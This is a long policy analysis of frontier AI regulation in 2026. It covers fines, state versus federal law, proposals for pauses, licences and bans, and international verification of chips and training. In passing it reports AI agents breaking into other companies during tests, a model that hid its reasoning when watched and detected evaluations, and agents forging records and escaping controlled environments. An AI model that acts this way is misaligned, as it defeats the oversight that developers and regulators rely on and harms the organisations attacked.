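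*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft procedure that would give the AI Office five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a maximum of ten years. Officials would have time to build a strong case, but a fine in 2036 for an incident in 2026 would probably concern models that nobody used any more.

American officials may get an answer sooner, because California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and is seeking an injunction and civil penalties.

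### Three per cent of turnover or a million dollars

The highest fine for a model provider under the AI Act is 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is larger. In California the maximum is $1 million per violation. In New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Revenue figures from Anthropic's prospectus can be used to compare these limits. The company had revenue of $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The last row of the table uses the third-quarter figure for the fourth quarter too, which assumes no growth.

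| Anthropic's turnover | 3% of it | Californian maximum fines needed to match |
|---|---|---|
| 2025: $4.59 billion | $138 million | 138 |
| January to September 2026: $33.24 billion | $997 million | 997 |
| All of 2026, estimated: $50.2 billion | $1.51 billion | 1,506 |

A European fine imposed in 2026 would be based on the first row, and one imposed in 2027 on the last. The maximum would grow about elevenfold in a year without any change in the law. California's cap stays the same however large the company becomes. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $1 million about every eight minutes.

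The number of violations matters a great deal in California. A missing framework might count as one violation, while a false statement repeated in ten reports might count as ten. A prosecutor would still struggle to find 1,500 violations in a single incident. The attorney general's lawsuit could also hurt a company by leading to an injunction or exposing internal documents in court.

The maximum European fine, 3 per cent of a year's turnover, might also fail to deter a company. It equals about 11 days' revenue, and a company that expected to gain more than that by releasing a model a month early might accept the risk. The company would also consider the chance that the Commission never finds out.

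Investor lawsuits may be a stronger threat to a listed company. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's prospectus disclosed that the company had delayed training a new model by more than a month to better protect its weights. Shareholders can sue over false statements in a prospectus, and their damages are not capped at $1 million. But such lawsuits protect people who lost money on shares, and they give a company a reason to describe its safety work accurately rather than to do more of it.

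### One federal rulebook or fifty

Technology companies complain less about any single state law than about having to follow many. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, warns that states could define the same products differently and impose conflicting requirements. His main example, reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), comes from online safety, where some states require websites to check users' ages but also restrict the personal data needed to do it.

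Frontier safety laws don't yet conflict in this way. The three states share their definitions and thresholds, and a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day limit. A company has to file more paperwork, but it can usually satisfy all three states by following the strictest rule. This would be harder if 20 states each required an audit by a different approved auditor.

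Schruers' association, CCIA, estimates that replacing state AI laws with a federal standard would be worth about $600 billion to the federal budget by 2035. Around $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers every kind of state AI law, so it is of little use for judging rules that apply to a handful of frontier developers.

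Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, and the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would displace some of them. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). He is right that a president can't cancel a state law by order, but courts could strike one down if it conflicted with a federal statute.

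Political pressure has stopped a state AI bill where the legal authority to block it was doubtful. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a law in 2026 that would have required safety plans and incident reports within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and that it died in the senate after a House committee had approved it without dissent.

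The leading federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. Their earlier draft, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would have overridden state laws for three years. Fiefia objects that three years is "a lifetime in AI". The July bill would bar states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

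Anthropic has taken both sides of this argument. It endorsed SB 53 in 2025, but in October 2026 a draft bill it had been promoting in Congress became public. The draft would have overridden state rules in the same three areas, according to Tech Trenches. An Anthropic policy official then said the company would revise the provision overriding state rules, and Amodei has since argued that federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed.

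The November elections made a minimum of this kind more likely. Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress and will take control in January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Later in November, Trahan published an outline that would turn the FRONTIER Act's ban into "floor preemption", which would let state laws stand if they protect people better than the federal law. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress.

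Somebody would then have to decide which law protects people better. A 72-hour deadline is stricter than a 15-day one. But if Congress required confidential reports to a federal agency that had the staff to check them, a judge might find it hard to say whether those reports or California's public ones protected people better.

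## Rules that slow, block or ban development

A developer can comply fully with the Californian, New York and Illinois laws and still release a model that its own risk report describes as dangerous, unless its published framework rules that out. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that transparency laws and similar measures were "not enough". According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted compulsory tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks and for automated research, and he wanted the government to be able to block models that failed.

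Seven kinds of rule would let someone stop a developer. The table lists them roughly in order of how much development they would stop, though a licence granted to every applicant would stop less than a short mandatory wait.

| Rule | Trigger | Who decides | How a breach might come to light | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown requirement | Training or running a covered model | The developer, or a regulator that can order a shutdown | Drills, or an incident in which the switch fails | Nothing, while the model runs |
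| Power to block release | A failed test | An agency or a tester it licenses | Customers start using the model | A passed test |
| Licence before training | A plan for a large training run | An agency | Use of chips and electricity, or a whistle-blower | Approval of the plan |
| Waiting period | A new model much more capable than earlier ones | Legislators set the length, and an agency may extend it | Records of which model did which research | A fixed date |
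| Capability ceiling | A test score at the limit | The companies jointly, or an agency | Comparable tests at every company | Proof of better safeguards |
| General pause | The law takes effect | Legislators | As for a licence | New rules, or a new law |
| Permanent ban | A system that fits the legal definition | Legislators, then an agency and the courts | Tests, inspections or a whistle-blower | Repeal |

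### Switches, blocked releases and licences

SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to put in place a way to shut a large model down completely before they started training it. The requirement covered only copies the developer controlled, so it would not have applied to copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. From December 2027, the person overseeing such a system must be able to halt it with a stop button or something like it.

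An off switch is useful only if somebody knows when to use it. OpenAI could presumably have ended its agents' runs at any point during the attack on Hugging Face, but it did not know they were responsible until the attack was over. Ending one run would also have left the agents' message board in place. A regulator could test for both problems with a drill that gives staff ten minutes to find and stop 1,000 agents, cancel their passwords and delete anything they have left for each other.

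A regulator with the power to block a model's release could act before any customer used it. The European Commission can already restrict access to a model in the EU. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order created only a voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. A proposal Anthropic made the same month would let an agency block risky models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that the agency would rate evaluators and assign them to companies, so that a developer could not choose the most lenient one.

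AI systems can do harm before they are released, as when OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test. To prevent that, a regulator would have to act before or during training, just as American nuclear regulators decide whether a company may start building a reactor. The usual comparison, with aviation, fits less well. A manufacturer needs a certificate before a new type of aircraft carries passengers, but an aircraft can't hurt anyone while it sits in a hangar.

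A regulator that licenses training has to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. Even AISI wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its Zero Energy range. The regulator would therefore do better to examine what it can see in advance, such as how the company guards its weights, who monitors the agents and what would make the company stop. A company would struggle to hide an unlicensed run on tens of thousands of chips from its own staff. Later training that uses far less computing power would be easier to hide, but it can also change what a model does.

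### Amodei's five principles

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, calls his plan "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation". It has five principles:

1. Companies would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and could block those that failed.
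3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, with access like that of employees.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, with no human involved.
5. Companies could not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability unless their safety measures had improved to match.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes the fifth principle as a power to block training as well as deployment, so it could stop the most development. Its effect would depend on where legislators set the levels and what they accepted as a matching improvement. A company could claim to have improved by hiring 50 more safety researchers, even if its monitors caught no more misbehaviour than before.

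Under Amodei's proposed speed limit, a company that trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days" before using it to improve future frontier models. People would use the time to study the new model, and an agency could extend the wait substantially. According to Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Amodei compares the limit to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

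A fixed wait matters more as research speeds up. In the earlier example based on Chan and colleagues' figures, software quality doubles nine times in about 17 months, and the last doubling takes about two weeks. Suppose that each doubling needs a new model and that research stands still during each wait. A 60-day wait would then stretch the 17 months to about 35, and a 90-day wait to about 44. With the 60-day wait, the first doubling would take 1.4 times as long, and the last five times as long. The true delay would be shorter, because staff could continue their research with the previous model during each wait.

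Companies could also dispute what the rule covers. A company could train several models, each slightly better than the last, and claim that none was "significantly" better. It could have the new model write practice problems for its successor and call this data rather than research. Safety work is also hard to separate from other work, because a model trained to follow instructions more reliably is both safer and easier to sell. At a company where AI writes most of the code, an inspector would need records of which version of a model wrote each piece.

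Amodei opposes a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that its benefits are large. He also believes that companies can build it safely, and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

### A ceiling that rises

On the same day, OpenAI published a shorter statement by Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. *People must remain in control of the future* proposes "evolving limits" on how far AI may surpass people. They argue that even a system whose goals perfectly matched what people want might be beyond human control if nobody could understand it. The limits would rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

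Altman and Brockman would measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token of a text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it 50% has a perplexity of 2. Lower is better. Perplexity is attractive to a regulator because it tends to fall smoothly as models improve, whereas a model can go from failing an exam to passing it in one generation.

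Comparing perplexity between companies is harder because their models can split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, each giving it a one-in-eight chance. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity is 8. If the other splits it into three tokens and gives each a 50% chance, its perplexity is 2. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who proposed the measure on 22 November, acknowledged that companies' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI also computes its figures on its own internal code, which outsiders can't check.

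Perplexity is also a poor way to compare AI with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse than even small language models at predicting the next token, so a limit on how smart AI may become "relative to people" would have to rely mostly on other tests.

The first threshold would depend on whether people can monitor a model, which at least addresses a known problem. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that somebody was reading. A shared rule might forbid training a more capable model until monitors caught, say, 99% of the misbehaviour that testers had planted.

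Altman and Brockman don't propose such a figure. Diario TI points out that they also don't set a first limit, choose anyone to verify it or attach a penalty to crossing it. Under their proposal, companies would agree on the standards among themselves, whereas Amodei wants them in law. In NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman calls the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

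### The Sanders-Casar ban

The strictest proposal in Congress comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. It would also halt work on other advanced AI until a new federal regulator was operating and had issued its rules.

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have described the ban in two ways. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. In their press release three weeks later, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the system must exceed humans across "most domains". Both versions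 also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity.

The choice of definition could decide whether the ban covers models already on sale. A chatbot that translates, writes software and summarises contracts as well as an ordinary person arguably matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. Showing that the chatbot exceeds people in most domains would be much harder, and a court would still have to decide whether "people" means average adults or the best experts. Testers could not safely check whether a system can disempower humanity by letting it try.

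The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Read literally, the ban would cover today's models, since AI agents have already invented false identities and forged their own records. Removing the ability to deceive may be impossible, because a model that can write convincing dialogue for a swindler can use the same ability to deceive people. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, so the sponsors presumably intend a narrower reading.

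A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would run the system. Companies would submit plans before development and need final approval before public deployment. The department would monitor frontier models throughout their existence, supervise the removal of abilities such as defeating a shutdown command, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as forced dissolution and a permanent end to its business.

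Prison sentences could work where a fine would not deter the company, because an engineer who risks 20 years in prison has a strong reason to refuse an order or report it. The threat works only if the engineer can tell that the project is illegal, which is harder if the law defines banned projects vaguely.

The pause would have no fixed length. The Department of Homeland Security opened about three months after Congress created it in 2002, but it absorbed 22 existing agencies. A department for AI would have to start largely from nothing and then write its rules. An administration that disliked the bill could issue lenient rules quickly, while one that wanted a longer pause could take years to write its rules.

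Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), drafted in March, is a cruder kind of pause. It would stop companies from building new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. Inspectors could easily spot a breach because data centres are very large. However, companies could still train new models in existing data centres.

Several employees of AI companies support the September bill. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself and not the company, thinks the most likely result of the present course is "an existential catastrophe for humanity", according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safeguards, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

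### What the companies have paused

No law made OpenAI or Anthropic slow down in 2026. In August OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold for a few weeks while it tightened security and tested GPT-6 Astra. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Brockman said the company stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects during a "security sprint".

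The August pause gave OpenAI time for repairs, but it did not establish whether Astra was safe. Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast on such questions, says that about half the time the model could detect that it was being tested. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A regulator with the power to block release would have faced the same uncertainty and needed a rule for whether to allow a release when safety is in doubt.

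Anthropic announced its own measures alongside Amodei's essay. It postponed the start of its next frontier model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said no security incident had prompted this delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it had not made enough progress by January. InfoCom reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work and more than 100 others are due to follow.

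Anthropic also bars each new model that advances the frontier from research on more capable models for 14 days after training, though the model can do safety research during that time. The next model won't begin pretraining before January, so the rule may not be seriously tested for months. According to Freedom Bunker's hostile *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. The company had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, as Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes.

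*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei describes a six-week training delay as "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay did not slow the other companies. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

Outsiders could confirm very little of this. Customers can see that a company has not released a model, but not whether its computers are idle or which model it uses for research. An evaluator inside Anthropic could check the 14-day rule against the company's records, but METR's stay there ended a month before Amodei announced the rule. OpenAI also has trouble checking what its competitors do. Altman and Brockman write that they make important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating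 according to comparable standards".

### Prospects in the new Congress

The Sanders-Casar bill had little chance in the Republican Congress of 2026 and will lapse in January unless the sponsors reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and their leaders have joined the calls for a law, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). That will make hearings and committee votes much easier to get. Passing a law will still be hard, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, so a strict law would almost certainly need many Republican votes.

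Some Republicans support AI oversight. In September a bipartisan group of ten House members urged their leaders to speed up the AI oversight bills before Congress, because agents had escaped from controlled environments. A year earlier, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill that would require something close to a licence for deployment. Developers would have to put their most advanced models through a Department of Energy testing programme before release, or pay at least $1 million for each day of violation. That bill will also lapse in January.

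If the FRONTIER Act's sponsors adopt Lori Trahan's plan to let more protective state laws stand, a state might be able to add a waiting period or a power to block release even if Congress did not. California would be the obvious candidate, since Anthropic and OpenAI are based there.

The companies' lobbying will also affect the result. Amodei has promised to make passing as much of his plan as possible "one of my top priorities". Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, likes much of the plan but doubts the promise. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported is the draft that became public in October. That draft would have stopped the government from blocking dangerous models unless they threatened imminent catastrophic harm. Bullock suggests writing a strong bill based on the essay and asking Anthropic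 to say publicly whether it supports the bill.

### The costs of slowing down

Vague definitions are a problem for all these proposals. A commentary in Lawfare warns that the definitions in current bills may not fit future models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a related weakness in OpenAI's policy framework of June 2026. The framework set out how federal law should override state law in far more detail than how to measure a model or set a threshold. A legislature could leave the definitions to an agency, which can revise them faster, but the agency would then also decide how strict the law is.

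Delay also postpones any benefits AI would bring. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of American deaths, as assumed earlier, a delay of 60 to 90 days would have to cut the risk of extinction by roughly 0.015 to 0.022 percentage points to save lives overall. Six such delays would have to cut it by up to six times as much. Rodriguez replies that slowing the development of new models does not deprive people of the existing ones, whose uses in science and medicine have hardly begun.

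Tim Fist and Saif Khan, policy researchers at the Institute for Progress, take the lost benefits seriously but still want the government to prepare. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, they favour steps that would do little harm if the danger is exaggerated and would make a slowdown possible if it is not. This fits the evidence better than an immediate pause or a refusal to plan for one, since nobody yet knows whether automated research will speed up as much as Chan and colleagues think it might.

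Other critics expect the rules to protect the companies that ask for them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that only frontier companies can afford the lawyers, so they will write the rules and keep others out. He also asks who would control the officials with the power to switch a model off. His first point is a good objection to licences, because an application costs a small company about as much as a large one. It is much weaker against a waiting period that covers only frontier models, which would hold back the leader while others caught up.

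Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to drastic measures in general. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that rules designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI is a normal technology, partly because such rules concentrate power in a few companies. They would rather make society better at withstanding attacks and accidents. Measures such as patching software and screening DNA orders would not conflict with a waiting period, but a ban on open-weight models would take tools away from the defenders they want to help.

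Opponents of regulation most often warn that China would catch up. Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". Amodei accepts part of this argument and wants tighter export controls to protect the American lead while companies slow down.

### Too short to matter?

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström says he thinks Amodei's plan would barely postpone a disaster. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond human control, so a 14-day wait for each generation would delay that by 84 days. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85, when the only safe course is to stop.

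By the same calculation, the waits that Amodei wants in law would gain 360 to 540 days. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The longer waits would therefore come close to what he thinks necessary, but the 14-day rule would not. Häggström warns that six generations may be far too many. With three, the longer waits would gain only six to nine months.

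How much the extra months would improve safety depends on whether lessons from today's models apply to much stronger ones. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models do misbehave, so researchers can look for the causes and test remedies. A year would be very valuable if they found a way to make agents reliably stay within their instructions. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue that good behaviour in a weak system is little evidence of how a much stronger one would behave. If they are right, the year might produce only a false sense of security.

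In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports compulsory risk reports and tests but thinks they would do little to constrain a company determined to evade them. He says Anthropic itself wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and uses another in practice. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company, since fear of China would then no longer be a reason to refuse.

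Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue, in an essay described by Common Dreams, that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so a regulator who judges models one by one may only give dangerous work "a stamp of approval". Their argument is stronger against licences and blocked releases than against waiting periods, because a wait applies whether or not anyone can tell the model is dangerous. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thinks even the 60 to 90 days is too short, and says nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating".

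### Stopping alone or together

Häggström believes that a company which might destroy the world should stop at once, whatever its rivals do. Campaigners call this approach "SURA", for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The objection is that the company's customers and best researchers would probably move to competitors, one of which might be less careful. Rodriguez points out that since 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

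More than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies have asked the government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. A letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September asked the companies to begin immediately, with a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. Amodei also wants the companies to set voluntary standards while legislators work, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

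American competition law may hinder AI companies from agreeing to slow development. If three companies agreed to delay their next models by six months, a court could treat the agreement much as it would treat one among three oil companies to pump less. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Congress could exempt such agreements, as it did in 1922 for farmers who sell their crops together.

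## International agreement and verification

Congress could let American AI companies slow down together by exempting them from competition law, but the exemption would not bind a developer in Hangzhou or Abu Dhabi. The harms cross borders easily. When an OpenAI agent reportedly got into Australian health data, the Australian government could investigate the breach but had no say over how OpenAI ran its tests. A criminal can download an open-weight model from one country and use it to attack a hospital in another, and a new disease would spread regardless of the laws where it began.

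The EU's power to keep a model off its market matters to any foreign company that wants European customers, but much less to a military laboratory that sells nothing. Strict national rules may also lead some companies to train their models in countries with looser rules.

### Two versions of the race

Governments will keep an agreement only if each expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. Suppose countries A and B can each either stop building more powerful AI or keep racing. The table lists A's payoff first, then B's, and higher numbers are better. The numbers are illustrative.

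| What the countries want | A's choice | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each wants the lead above all | A stops | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| | A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Both fear the same disaster | A stops | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| | A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If countries A and B each want the lead above all, A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B stops, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1, although both would have got 3 by stopping. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Proof that B has stopped doesn't help, because A would still get more by racing. Inspections are useful here only if cheating also carries a penalty. A penalty of 2 would deter A if inspectors had a better than even chance of catching it cheating.

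If countries A and B fear the same disaster, A prefers to stop racing as long as B stops too, so its choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to stop. If A sees a 40% chance that B will stop, racing is worth 1.8 to A on average and stopping 1.6, so A races. If inspections raised A's estimate to 80%, stopping would be worth 3.2 and racing 2.6, so A would stop. Verification can therefore end this kind of race without penalties, by showing each side what the other is doing.

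Inspectors can also help by detecting cheating early. Suppose A would discover B's secret project soon enough to restart its own, making the outcome of being deceived worth 0.8 to A instead of zero. A would then stop if it thought the chance of B stopping was above about 17%, instead of 50%.

The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. Some of those involved reportedly assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

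Nobody knows which version of the table fits the United States and China, and each country may fit a different one. President Trump's remark that whoever wins superintelligence "wins" matches the version in which countries race for the lead. In November 2026 he sounded closer to the other version when he said of the technology, "Problem is, it may be too super" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

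### What inspectors could check

Computer chips are the easiest place to start verification. Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University notes that each of the goods nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes registering each advanced chip under a unique identity, tracking its owners, and auditing a random sample of chips. Inspectors could then check how many chips a factory made and whether they were where their owners said.

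The register would miss chips sold before it began and chips made in factories outside the agreement. Smuggling would be another problem. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research centre, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 were all Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip of the time, and ran together at 40% of their top speed, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks.

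Large data centres are hard to hide. Satellites can photograph the buildings and cooling equipment, and electricity companies know how much power each site uses. Belfield estimates that the largest training run possible in 2030 would need tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and 5 gigawatts, about as much power as a city of a million people uses. But an inspector looking from outside can't tell whether the chips are training a model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather.

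Smaller data centres are also much easier to conceal. At the same 40% of peak speed, a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s, which would use roughly 45 megawatts. If better methods cut the compute needed for the same ability by two-thirds each year, about 1,200 chips would be enough after three years. They would use less than 2 megawatts, and a satellite would be very unlikely to identify the building.

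To check training runs, inspectors would need information from the chips. Belfield describes a method that the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. An auditor sends random chips a cryptographic puzzle, and a chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing, so the company can keep its work secret.

Random checks work well against large secret training runs. If a company secretly uses 10% of its chips, an auditor who checks 50 chips has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one that is being used secretly. If the company secretly uses only 1%, the chance falls to about 39%, and the auditor would have to check about 300 chips to reach 95%. As training requires less computing power, a company can cheat with a smaller share of its chips. It could also declare training as other work. Reinforcement learning,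 for example, is easy to pass off as serving customers because the model spends much of its time producing answers.

On-site inspectors could open the racks, check that nobody had tampered with the chips, compare the hardware with the usage reports and interview staff. They would still see only the sites they knew about. Governments might also refuse to let them in, fearing that an inspector would steal a model's weights or learn how to break in. This fear is reasonable because, according to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 could reliably keep out organised criminals or a dishonest employee, let alone a foreign state. If training became cheaper, inspectors would have more work because many more buildings could hold a dangerous project.

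None of these checks would catch every violation, but together they would force a violator to hide chips, electricity and staff, any of whom could reveal the project. The checks seem good enough to detect the very largest projects today. They would be much less reassuring in five years if training costs kept falling by two-thirds a year, because a project that needs 100,000 chips now would then need about 400.

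### The nuclear model

Belfield borrows heavily from nuclear arms control. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting records, seals, cameras and inspections to check that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons.

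He proposes four institutions for AI. National regulators would examine large training runs in advance and could refuse to approve them. An International AI Agency would make national rules more alike, monitor whether countries followed them and share the technology's benefits. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would stop countries without certified regulation from importing advanced chips. The United States and its allies could train frontier models in a joint project with strict security.

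A country that wanted AI chips would have to accept inspection, just as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered reactors in exchange for safeguards. Unlike plutonium, which stays usable for thousands of years, chips become obsolete within a few, so a country cut off for breaking the rules would soon need replacements.

The joint project fits less well with the rest. Belfield thinks it could be less adversarial than rival national projects, but his plan leaves agreements with adversaries until its last phase. China might reasonably see the earlier phases as an American-led attempt to win the race, which would give it a reason to speed up.

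Nuclear inspectors also have a more stable target. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that figure stays fixed, while the computing power needed to train an AI model to a given level of capability falls by roughly two-thirds every year. Inspectors can detect enriched uranium with instruments, and nobody can copy it. A model's weights fit on a few hard drives, and a thief needs far fewer chips to run the model than the developer needed to train it.

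Civilian and dangerous uses are also easier to separate for nuclear technology than for AI. A power station needs uranium enriched to about 5%, while a bomb usually needs about 90%. The same AI model can find a software flaw for a company that wants to fix it or for a criminal who wants to exploit it.

Even with these advantages, the nuclear system has failed several times. Before 1991 the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme. The agency has since gained stronger powers in countries that accept them. In 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium, but the country left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Still, nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people expected in the 1960s, so an imperfect agreement may be well worth having.

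The world survived a few extra countries getting nuclear weapons, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, it might not survive a single violation of an AI agreement. Belfield also expects the institutions he proposes to take years or decades to build. He acknowledges that they would make much less sense if training could be spread over many small sites or if better algorithms greatly reduced the need for chips.

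### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

A November 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, tries to deal with falling training costs. The draft, Scher and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China and sets its main limits far below those in current laws.

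| Activity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | Banned above 10^24 FLOP; monitored above 10^22 |
| Further training of an existing model | Banned above 10^23 FLOP |
| Owning AI chips | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s only in monitored facilities |
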